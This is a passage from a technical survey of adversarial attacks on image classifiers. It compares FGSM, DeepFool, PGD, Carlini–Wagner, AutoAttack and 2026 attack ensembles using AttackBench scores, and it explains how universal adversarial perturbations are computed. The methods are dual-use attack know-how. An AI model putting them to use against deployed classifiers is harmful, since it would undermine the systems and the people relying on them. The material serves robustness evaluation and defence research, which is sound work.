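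Choosing ε separately for each image would not remove every failure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not make the classifier mislabel every image, however large they made ε.

### Targeted and untargeted results

Carlini and Wagner agreed in 2016 that DeepFool finds adversarial examples closer to the original image than L-BFGS does. They reported that their own attacks produced less total distortion than the best earlier methods in every case they tried on undefended networks. They also noted that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

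Comparing a targeted attack with an untargeted one requires a rule for choosing the target. In Carlini and Wagner's tests of penalties on MNIST, the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbation for their preferred penalty was 1.94 for the easiest wrong label, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so its norm should be compared with 1.94. Using random targets instead would raise the Carlini–Wagner norm by 79%. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner approximated the easiest label by trying 100 randomly chosen classes.

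The penalty tests also took thousands of times as many passes as DeepFool often needs. A smaller perturbation found with that much computation is evidence of how close an attack can get, but it doesn't show which attack to use when computation is limited.

### AttackBench: the same limit for every attack

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench because papers on new attacks reported improvements over older ones while using different networks, settings and numbers of passes. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. The CIFAR-10 tests used all 10,000 test images and five networks, four of them defended. The ImageNet tests used 5,000 photographs and four networks, three of them defended. All attacks were untargeted, and nearly all used their default settings.

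The benchmark allows each attack at most 2,000 passes per image and counts them with a wrapper around the network. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but can no longer make progress. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example found, because some programs return their last result instead of their best.

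Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to find a small perturbation. The benchmark doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then runs a binary search between them. This gives FGSM a separate ε for each image, which removes one of the disadvantages it had in the 2015 comparison.

The benchmark's optimality score compares areas under curves of robust accuracy against budget. For each image, it takes the smallest perturbation found by any tested attack, and these distances give the best known curve. Let A be the area under one attack's curve, A* the area under the best curve, and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. If R is ordinary accuracy multiplied by ε₀, the score is

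(R − A) / (R − A*)

Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known perturbation on every image. A score of 0% means it found no adversarial examples within ε₀ except images the network already mislabelled.

A score can rank attacks on one network, but it does not give the percentage by which their perturbations are too long. Suppose a network correctly classifies four images, and their smallest known perturbations have norms 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attack whose perturbations are always 50% too long finds norms of 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. Norms above ε₀ = 4 count as 4, so the score is (4 − 3.125)/(4 − 2.5), or 58%. If the fourth image's smallest known norm were 10 instead of 4, ε₀ would also be 10, and the same attack would score 88%.

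### FGSM and DeepFool under the same rules

Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, DDN and Auto-PGD both scored 92.9%. DeepFool and FGSM are in the benchmark's table of the weakest results. DeepFool scored 40.6% in ℓ2 and 46.8% in ℓ∞, while FGSM scored 37.9% in ℓ2 and 62.9% in ℓ∞. With a separate ε for each image, FGSM did better than DeepFool in ℓ∞, the reverse of the 2015 result.

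Poor code does not explain DeepFool's ℓ2 result, even though that table is meant to show the worst implementations. The original program averaged 40.7%, almost the same as the listed version's 40.6%, and another library's version scored only 32.3%. In ℓ∞, Cinà and colleagues tested only one DeepFool implementation.

The averages combine very different networks. The next table gives the scores for each, using the same software library for both attacks.

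| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool, ℓ2 | FGSM, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FGSM, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2% | 45.5% | 67.0% | 56.2% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 45.6% | 79.5% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training meant to cover unseen attacks | 27.1% | 25.6% | 27.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 0.9% | 38.6% | 0.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0% | 35.9% | 59.7% | 60.3% |

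DeepFool beats FGSM in both norms on the undefended network, which is the closest to the conditions of 2015. It also leads on three of the four defended networks in ℓ2, but on none of them in ℓ∞, where it nearly ties FGSM on the last. Leaving out the network with gradient obfuscation raises DeepFool's ℓ∞ average to 58.3% and FGSM's to 65.7%.

Gradient obfuscation makes gradients misleading without necessarily moving the decision boundary. This network obfuscates its gradients by keeping only the largest activations in a layer and setting the rest to zero. DeepFool still changed the label of every image in ℓ2, so its score of 0.9% means its perturbations were far too long. When the gradient is too small, DeepFool overestimates the distance to the boundary and takes too long a step.

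FAB's results also support this explanation because FAB uses the same estimate of the distance to the boundary. In ℓ2, its original program scored 1.4% on the obfuscated network and at least 84% on the other four. On the network trained for unseen attacks, FAB scored 96.8% and DeepFool 27.1%. FAB's additional corrections therefore worked on that network, but they were not enough on the obfuscated one, where the distance estimate was badly wrong.

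### What more computation buys

The trade-off between computation and perturbation size is clearest on the undefended network. The table below uses results from AttackBench and counts forward and backward passes together. It includes a trust-region attack, which adjusts the length of each step to the range where its local approximation of the network seems reliable.

| Attack | ℓ2 score | Passes | ℓ∞ score | Passes |
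|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a search over ε | 45.5% | 60 | 56.2% | 60 |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 161 | 67.0% | 95 |
| Trust-region attack | 87.6% | 81 | 84.9% | 24 |
| PGD with a search over ε | 93.6% | 1,990 | 95.4% | 1,990 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 1,998 | 61.0% | 1,514 |
| FAB | 96.8% | 1,855 | 97.7% | 1,890 |
| FMN | 97.6% | 2,000 | 97.0% | 2,000 |
| Auto-PGD with a search over ε | 97.9% | 1,896 | 99.0% | 1,896 |
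| DDN | 98.0% | 2,000 | – | – |

FGSM's 60 passes are more than it needs, because the benchmark computes the same gradient again for each ε.

DeepFool needs less computation than the table suggests. Its original program scored the same 67.2% in ℓ2 with only 28 passes, although it fooled 96.3% of the images instead of all of them. The trust-region attack is a better low-computation attack in this comparison, scoring 84.9% in ℓ∞ with 24 passes. But on the network that combined adversarial training with data augmentation, it fooled only 37.5% of the images in ℓ2, while DeepFool fooled them all.

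The Carlini–Wagner attack scored 96.0% in ℓ2 with 2,000 passes, compared with the 400,000 used in the penalty tests, so most of that longer search brings little benefit on this network. Its much lower score in ℓ∞ may be due to the repeated rounds of optimisation it uses to reduce the largest change to any pixel.

The middling scores call for caution. One library's version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended network, and it succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably ones the network already mislabelled. By the definition above, the attack should score about zero, but its listed ℓ2 score is 66.2%, only one point below DeepFool's. The gap between DeepFool and FGSM on this network may therefore be less reliable than it appears.

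### The effect of the software

Scores can differ more between two implementations of the same attack than between two different attacks. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while another library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy as its loss, while the other version used the difference of logits ratio. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, FMN scored 97.6% in ℓ2 with its original code and 66.2% in one of the libraries.

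Running times depend on the software too. In the ℓ∞ tests on the same CIFAR-10 network, the original Auto-PGD took 711.5 seconds and another version took 263.7, though the faster one used slightly more passes. Counting passes removes differences in hardware and programming, but it doesn't show how long a user has to wait.

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks scaled or projected the gradient so that its original length did not control the step. None of the attacks ranked first used a fixed step size. Only a few of the top-ranked attacks used momentum or Adam, so neither seems essential when the attacker knows the network. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which is a reason to combine several.

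### AutoAttack and the ensembles of 2026

In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss, FAB, and Square, a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients. RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed perturbation budget.

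The number of passes AutoAttack needs depends on how many images survive. In the ℓ∞ tests that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Frontiers*, it averaged 192 passes per image on a CIFAR-10 network where no images survived and 6,687 on another where 67.8% survived. These figures imply that an image that survives the whole sequence of attacks takes about 9,800 passes.

Scionis and colleagues wanted a combination of attacks that would estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy within a computational budget set in advance. They began with seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its norm limit during the run. The seven did not include FGSM or DeepFool. They also allowed random restarts and runs targeted at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and counted a targeted run as a success if it produced any wrong label.

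The selection procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to the run that raises the average optimality score most per additional pass, until it reaches the limit. For ℓ∞ and a limit of 12,000 passes, it assigned 7,500 to the new version of Auto-PGD, 3,500 to a primal-dual gradient attack and 1,000 to FMN.

Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network. The table gives the results on those 13 at 12,000 passes.

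| Norm | Networks where the ensemble at least matched AutoAttack over the whole curve | At the standard ε | Mean robust accuracy at the standard ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so AutoAttack keeps a slight advantage in ℓ∞ at the budget where it is normally used. The ensembles gain most in ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified at the standard ℓ2 budget, and the ensemble lowered this to 15.5%. But AutoAttack averaged only 2,204 passes there, so part of the gain may come from additional computation. On a more robust CIFAR-10 network, the ensemble lowered accuracy to 70.5% with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack lowered it to 71.1% with 7,006.

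The comparison of whole curves is somewhat biased towards the ensembles, for two reasons. The best known perturbations came from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles' members. Also, AutoAttack does not produce a whole curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each network and joined the results with straight lines. AutoAttack looks weaker than it is wherever the true curve lies below these lines. The comparison at the standard ε has neither problem.

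The study tested 30 networks, all with defences, so it gives no direct evidence about undefended classifiers. The ensembles also use only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks do not faithfully test defences that rely on gradient obfuscation. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes one attack that needs no gradients.

### Why a ranking can change with ε

Suppose one network has an ordinary accuracy of 90% and loses 10 percentage points for each unit of budget, while another starts at 75% and loses 5 points. The first is more robust at a budget of 2, by 70% to 65%. They are equal at 3, and the second leads by 55% to 50% at 4. A leaderboard based only on results at a budget of 2 would rank the first network higher.

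The robustness ranking of real networks can also change with the attack budget. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with one trained against ℓ∞ alone. Under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network trained against all three classified 58.9% of images correctly, compared with 71.1% for the one trained against ℓ∞ alone. At larger budgets the order reversed. Over the range of ℓ2 budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

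Scionis and colleagues therefore rank defences by the area under their curves. They divide each area by that of a hypothetical network that needs, for each image, the largest perturbation that any tested network needed. By this measure, the network trained against three norms leads in ℓ2 by 60.4% to 59.5%.

The area removes the need to choose one ε, but it gives every budget up to the limit the same weight, so a user who cares only about perturbations too small to see may prefer the network that performs best at small budgets. The area also depends on the norm. The network that ranked first among the CIFAR-10 defences in ℓ∞ ranked 16th of 20 in ℓ2.

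With whole curves, evaluators can also stop a test early, because more computation can only lower a network's estimated robustness. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is below an older defence's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new one cannot reverse the result. If the curves are close, evaluators can resume the test from where it stopped.

### Transfer to another network

Nearly all these comparisons are of white-box attacks. For a black-box attacker who works on a substitute network, the smallest successful perturbation is usually a poor choice, because it barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary and the target's boundary may be slightly further away.

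The two-pixel classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 can serve as the substitute and g(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.8 as the target. A negative score means label B, and both classifiers label the point (1, 1) as A.

| Perturbation computed on f | ℓ2 norm | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, enlarged by 2% | 0.645 | −0.04 | 0.57 |
| The same direction, lengthened | 0.849 | −0.68 | 0.05 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.6 | 0.849 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

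DeepFool's perturbation changes the label on f but not on g. Even when lengthened to match the ℓ2 norm of FGSM's perturbation, it does not fool g, although it lowers f more than FGSM does. DeepFool follows the exact weights of f, while FGSM uses only their signs, which g shares. FGSM works particularly well on g because g's two weights are equal, and the result could differ with other weights.

The example also shows why a fair test of transfer has to compare perturbations of equal size. If one attack stops at the decision boundary and another uses its whole budget, a difference in transfer may only reflect the difference in size. An attacker can push a minimum-norm perturbation further past the boundary by scaling it up, or by requiring higher confidence in the wrong label, as Carlini and Wagner did against distilled networks.

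Taking more steps does not always make an attack transfer better. Iterative attacks can raise the substitute's loss much further than FGSM does, but they may do so by following details of the substitute's gradient that the target does not share. FGSM's single step relies less on these details, so it can transfer better at the same ε even though it is a weaker white-box attack. Kurakin and colleagues observed a related effect when they printed and photographed attacked images. FGSM's perturbations survived this process better than the subtler ones from the iterative methods.

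The momentum iterative method tries to keep the benefit of repeated steps while following directions that persist. It adds each new gradient to a running total:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁))

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm prevents a single large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ determines how much of the earlier total remains. Setting μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method, while μ = 1 adds all the scaled gradients equally. A direction that reverses from one step to the next largely cancels, while a consistent direction grows. The hope is that consistent directions are more likely to work on another network too.

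Momentum can also help on the network being attacked. In the earlier two-pixel example with a budget of 0.22, PGD with steps of 0.1 alternated forever between (0.1, 0.22) and (0.2, 0.22). With μ = 1 and the same step size, the attack reaches the corner, (0.22, 0.22), on the third step and stays there on the fourth. By the fifth, opposing gradients have reversed the sign of the accumulated gradient for the first pixel, so the attack moves to (0.12, 0.22), where f is −0.002 and the label changes.

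### Choosing an attack

The table lists costs and results together. The percentages are AttackBench scores on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, from runs of up to 2,000 passes unless the table gives a smaller number.

| Attack | Passes per image | Norm | Typical strength | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 for one ε | Usually ℓ∞ | 56% in ℓ∞ with a search over ε | A quick check, or a baseline for transfer |
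| PGD | 2 per step | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 94% in ℓ2 and 95% in ℓ∞ with a search over ε | Testing at a chosen budget |
| Momentum iterative method | 2 per step | Usually ℓ∞ | Depends on the substitute and the target | Transfer to an unknown network |
| L-BFGS | A full optimisation for each value of c | ℓ2 | Perturbations 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's in 2015 | Reproducing early results |
| Carlini–Wagner | About 2,000 to 400,000 | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 96% in ℓ2 with about 2,000 passes | A chosen wrong label or confidence margin |
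| DeepFool | 28 to 161 in the ℓ2 tests | ℓ2, with versions for other norms | 67% in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but much less reliable on some defences | A rough distance estimate on an undefended network |
| DDN and FMN | 2 per step | ℓ2 for DDN; ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ for FMN | About 98% in ℓ2 | Measuring the smallest perturbation |
| Auto-PGD | 200 for 100 steps at one ε | ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 98% in ℓ2 and 99% in ℓ∞ with a search over ε | Testing at one budget, or a close distance estimate with a search |
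| AutoAttack | About 190 to 9,800, depending on whether the image survives | ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Slightly ahead of the 2026 ensembles in ℓ∞ at the standard ε | Comparing defences at one budget |
| Ensembles of Scionis and colleagues | 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | At least as strong as AutoAttack on most defences over whole curves | Measuring robustness at many budgets |

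## How a universal perturbation is computed

Every attack compared so far starts again from scratch on each new image. A universal attack does its computation in advance, on a sample of images, and produces one pattern v that the attacker can add to any image later. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set two conditions for such a pattern in 2016:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

P is the probability over images drawn from the chosen source, so δ = 0.2 requires a fooling rate of at least 80%. Nobody can test every natural photograph, so the attacker computes v on a sample and measures the fooling rate on images outside that sample.

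### One push at a time

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds v from DeepFool perturbations.

1. The pattern v starts at zero.
2. The algorithm takes the sample images in turn. If adding v already changes an image's label, it goes on to the next image.
3. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from x + v to find the smallest extra push Δv that changes the image's original label.
4. It adds Δv to v and projects the result back into the budget, as PGD does.
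5. After a pass over the whole sample, it measures the fooling rate there. It stops if the rate has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise makes another pass.

An example with three two-pixel images shows how the pushes interact. Let the budget be 10 grey levels in ℓ∞, and let the boundaries be straight, so that DeepFool's push is exact. Each image has a lead, the score by which its original label is ahead of its closest rival once v = (v₁, v₂) has been added:

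Image 1: 6 − v₁

Image 2: 2 + v₁ − v₂

Image 3: 35 − v₁ − 3v₂

For simplicity, an image counts as fooled as soon as its lead reaches zero.

| Pass | Image | Lead before | Extra push | v after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | (−4, 4) | (2, 4) |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | (2.1, 6.3) | (4.1, 10) |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | (1.9, 0) | (6, 10) |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | none | (6, 10) |
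| 2 | 3 | −1 | none | (6, 10) |

The push for image 2 lowers the first pixel from 6 to 2, which returns image 1 to its old label. The push for image 3 would raise the second pixel to 10.3, but the projection cuts it to 10 and leaves the image just short of its boundary. After the first pass, only image 2 has a new label. In the second pass, the push for image 1 happens to change image 3's label as well.

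The result depends on the order of the images. If the algorithm processes them in the order 2, 1, 3, it ends at (7.7, 9.7) instead of (6, 10). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated five patterns for GoogLeNet by shuffling the sample. The patterns looked alike, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles.

The algorithm is not guaranteed to find a pattern that meets both conditions. A push that makes the pattern fool the classifier on one image can stop it from working on others, and if the target rate is too high, the passes can go on forever. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) say such conflicts cause oscillations that often end in a poor result. Their method replaces the sequence of pushes with a single optimisation over all examples. They designed it for data whose features must obey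 rules, such as loan applications, network traffic and sensor readings, and did not test it on photographs.

The algorithm is also slow, because it may have to run DeepFool once for every sample image in every pass. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet in 2015, and at that speed one pass over 10,000 images could take 2.2 hours.

### The results of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their patterns on 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. The six networks included three from the VGG family, of which VGG-F is the smallest. They limited the norm to 2,000 for ℓ2 patterns and 10 for ℓ∞ patterns, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

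| Network | ℓ2, validation images | ℓ∞, sample images | ℓ∞, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

For the ℓ∞ patterns, the fooling rates on new images were within two percentage points of those on the sample, so the patterns had barely overfit the images used to compute them. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

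The ℓ∞ results on the larger networks seem weak compared with the ℓ2 results. A pattern that changes every value of a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph by 10 levels has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, almost twice the ℓ2 budget, yet the ℓ∞ pattern for VGG-16 had a fooling rate 12 percentage points lower than the ℓ2 pattern. This may be because the algorithm always computes the push with the smallest ℓ2 norm, even when the budget is in ℓ∞, and then clips the result. Later methods reached a fooling rate of 98% on VGG-16 with the same ℓ∞ budget, so the algorithm, rather than the size of the pattern, limited the 2016 results.

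### Dominant labels

Fooled images receive some of the thousand ImageNet labels more often than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from one class to another whenever most images of the first were misclassified as the second. The graph split into separate groups, and most arrows within each group led to a single label, which they called a dominant label. The algorithm found these labels without being told to aim for particular classes. The researchers suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from many different images.

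Dominant labels are also more likely because one pattern has to fool the classifier on every class. A pattern that pushes images of class A into class B tends to move images of class B further from the boundary with A, so they keep their label. A push towards a third class can change the labels of both. Only images that already have the dominant label are sure to keep it. A pattern that gave every image the same label would therefore have a fooling rate of about 99.9% on ImageNet, which has 50 validation images in each of 1,000 classes, and about 90% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes.

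Later work found that a network classifies the pattern itself much as it would a picture of an object. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, computed a pattern on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. The network classified the whole pattern as a safe, and enlarged crops of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, cite an earlier finding that the pattern dominates the prediction, while the photograph underneath acts somewhat like random noise.

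### Why a fooling rate is not an error rate

The fooling rate also counts changes to labels that were already wrong, so it can be much higher than the drop in accuracy. The universal perturbation changed 93.3% of CaffeNet's labels, but the network's accuracy was 57.4% before the attack, so accuracy could not fall by more than 57.4 points.

A changed label can also become correct. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 60% and a pattern has a fooling rate of 30%. Accuracy could fall to 30% if every changed label was correct before, or rise to 90% if every changed label was wrong and became correct. Such a rise is very unlikely because the changed labels are mostly a few dominant ones, and few images belong to those classes. Accuracy can never drop by more than the fooling rate, so when a paper reports only accuracy, the drop is a minimum for the fooling rate.

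### Gradient ascent over mini-batches

Most later methods dispense with DeepFool and treat the universal attack as a fixed-budget problem over many images:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ loss(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) over v, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

Here yᵢ is the label the network gives image i before the attack. SPGD, a method from 2020, solves this problem with PGD on small random groups of images, called mini-batches. At each step it adds up the gradients from the b images in a mini-batch and moves every pixel by the same amount:

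v ← clip(v + α · sign(g₁ + … + g_b))

The three-image example shows the advantage of adding the gradients before moving. The attack lowers the sum of the leads in steps of 1, leaving out any image whose lead has reached zero. The first six steps raise both pixels to reach (6, 6), where image 1 is fooled. The gradients of images 2 and 3 then cancel for the first pixel, so only the second pixel rises, to 8, which fools image 2. Two more steps for image 3 lead to (8, 10), where all three images have new labels. Because the opposing gradients for the first pixel cancel before the attack moves, it never has to reverse an earlier change.

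In their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) report that this approach was 13 times faster than the original algorithm. It can process a whole mini-batch at once on a graphics processor, whereas the original works on one image at a time. The faster method also caps each image's loss so that a few badly misclassified images don't dominate the average.

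Computing a universal perturbation takes modest computation for an attack on many images. A plain version that goes through 10,000 images 20 times takes 400,000 passes, as many as Carlini and Wagner used for one image and one target in their penalty tests.

Later refinements changed the optimiser, the loss and the images. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) replaced signed steps with Adam and compared two losses. Its pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 86.8% of images with cross-entropy, and on 90.2% with a loss based on the logit gap, which stops counting an image once its label has changed. Another method, SGA, combines gradients from several small mini-batches to imitate a large one.

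Zhang, Xu and colleagues went further with DM-UAP, which makes the network harder to fool on each mini-batch before updating the pattern v. It first adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss on the mini-batch, then adjusts the images to lower it further. It then changes v to raise the loss on the adjusted images and weights. The permitted adjustments start small and grow over the 20 rounds. They reason that a pattern which fools many slightly different versions of a network should also work on new images and other networks.

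On five networks, DM-UAP had a mean fooling rate of 95.9%, compared with 95.0% for SGA and 82.5% for the original algorithm. The small gain over SGA takes much more computation. With ten steps each for the weights and the images, an update takes about 42 passes per image, whereas plain gradient ascent takes two. The extra computation is easier to justify when images are scarce, since DM-UAP improved on the best earlier method by an average of 12.1% with only 500 images.

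### Generator networks

Another approach is to train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the pattern. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues feed a fixed random pattern into the generator and scale its output to fit the budget. They add the result to photographs, pass these to the classifier and use the classifier's loss to update the generator's weights. The attacker needs the generator only during training, because the fixed input always gives the same output.

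With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, this method fooled VGG-19 on 94.9% of validation images, about ten points more than the original algorithm. On ResNet-152 it fooled 79.5%, nine points fewer than the original. The gains under ℓ∞ were small, with 80.1% on VGG-19 compared with the original's 77.8%. The ℓ2 pattern for VGG-16 contained a bird-like shape in one corner, while the ℓ∞ patterns spread the change over the whole image. This difference is consistent with the norms, since only ℓ2 lets an attacker concentrate the budget in one region.

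Chaubey and colleagues describe two other generators, which can produce many patterns because they take a new random vector each time. The first, the universal adversarial network, combines a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's with a penalty on the pattern's norm. The second, NAG, adds a term that rewards different patterns for producing different activations in the classifier, to keep the generator from producing only one pattern. The two generators' fooling rates on VGG-19 were 84.6% and 83.8%, respectively. Direct gradient ascent later passed 94% on the same network, so an attacker who wants just one strong pattern has little reason to train a generator. Varied patterns are still useful for training a defence.

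### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Another construction ignores the final label and looks for a pattern that disturbs one of the network's hidden layers as much as possible. For a small perturbation v, the change in the layer's output is approximately J(x)v. Here J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of each output of the layer with respect to each pixel. The attacker stacks the Jacobians of several images into one tall matrix J and solves

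maximise ‖Jv‖_q over v, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = ξ

When both norms are ℓ2, the solution is the leading singular vector of J, the direction that J stretches most. The power method finds it by multiplying a starting vector by J and then by the transpose of J, rescaling the result and repeating.

Suppose one unit has gradient (3, 1) on the first image and (1, 3) on the second. Starting from (1, 0), one round gives (0.86, 0.51) and the next gives (0.75, 0.66). The vectors approach (0.71, 0.71), which raises the unit's output by the same amount on both images. A full network's Jacobian is very large, but the method uses only its products with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without storing the matrix.

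Chaubey and colleagues report that with only 64 images, this method fooled VGG-19 on 60% of photographs. However, its objective is only loosely connected to fooling the classifier. A large disturbance in a hidden layer does not necessarily change the label, and the formula gives v and −v the same score even though one may fool more images than the other.

### Patterns computed without photographs

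An attacker who has a network's weights may not have any suitable images. Fast Feature Fool, from 2017, handles this case by feeding the pattern itself into the network and making the layers respond as strongly as possible. It minimises

−log(a₁ · a₂ · … · a_K)

where aᵢ is the average activation of convolutional layer i. The product encourages every layer to respond, because one layer with an average near zero would make the whole product small. When the attacker adds the finished pattern to a photograph, these spurious responses interfere with the ones the photograph would normally cause. A successor, GD-UAP, uses the ℓ2 norm of each layer's activations instead of the average.

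A third method, called Ask, Acquire and Attack, first makes substitute images by changing random noise until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. After doing this for every class, it trains a generator on these images as if they were photographs.

Lee and colleagues' method, PSP-UAP, makes its substitute images from the pattern itself. It adds random noise to the current pattern, cuts out regions and enlarges them. Different regions resemble different classes, so they vary more than noise alone. The method then rotates, rescales or shuffles the parts of each region and gives more weight to regions that the pattern does not yet affect much.

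The next table compares fooling rates on ImageNet validation images. The mean covers AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all from 2015 or earlier. The figures come from Chaubey and colleagues, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Photographs used | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 10,000 | 78.9% | 77.8% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
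| Singular vectors | 64 | – | 60.0% | – | – |
| NAG (generator) | Yes, number not listed | 90.4% | 83.8% | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| SGA | 10,000 | 90.6% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| DM-UAP | 10,000 | 93.3% | 97.8% | 92.9% | 95.9% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 56.4% | 43.6% | – | – |
| Ask, Acquire and Attack | None | 75.3% | 72.8% | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| PSP-UAP | None | 81.4% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 90.0% |

Early methods that used no photographs were clearly weaker than the original algorithm. By 2025 the best photograph-free methods outperformed it on average, though they trailed the best methods that used photographs by about six points. A lack of images is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to an attacker who has the classifier's weights.

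The "data-free" methods Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP compute the gradient without photographs, but they can use a small set of real images to determine when to stop. Published figures for the same method can differ widely. GD-UAP scores 40.9% on VGG-19 in the survey by Chaubey and colleagues and 87.3% in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. Some versions of GD-UAP add random noise with the statistics of real images, which may explain the gap.

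### Choosing the victims or the label

A pattern that makes a classifier fail on nearly everything is easy to notice, so Zhang, Benz and colleagues tried to limit the damage to chosen classes. Computing the pattern only on images of those classes did not work. On CIFAR-100, a pattern computed on five classes lowered accuracy on those classes by 63 points, but also lowered it on the other 95 by 54 points.

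They therefore filled half of each mini-batch with images from the chosen classes and half with other images. One loss pushed the classifier's predictions away from the labels on the first half, and another encouraged predictions that matched the labels on the second half. Accuracy then fell by 49 points on the five chosen classes and by 17 on the rest.

The results on ImageNet, with a larger ℓ∞ budget of 15, depended on the classes. With ResNet-152, accuracy fell by 79 points on three aircraft classes and by 16 points on all other classes. With VGG-16, it fell by 20 points on three classes of space objects and by 18.5 points on the rest, so the attack was hardly selective. Even in the aircraft case, someone monitoring the classifier's overall accuracy would probably notice a drop of 16 points.

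An attacker may instead want every image to receive one particular label. Poursaeed and colleagues trained their generator to do this on Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Across ten randomly chosen target classes, an average of 52.0% of validation images received the intended label. The rate was 74.1% for "soccer ball", and the patterns visibly contained features of their targets. When the generator could produce a different perturbation for each image, the average rose to 89.1%. Requiring a single pattern therefore lowered the success rate by 37 points, much more than it seems to when any wrong label will do.

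### Search without gradients

All these constructions need the network's gradients, whereas an evolutionary search needs only its outputs. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, keep a population of 50 candidate patterns and score each by how many images it makes the network misclassify, minus a penalty if the pattern's norm is too large. They combine the better candidates by taking each pixel value from one of two parents at random, change a few values at random, and repeat. They lower the permitted norm each generation, and replace the 64 test images every four generations so that the patterns do not adapt to one set.

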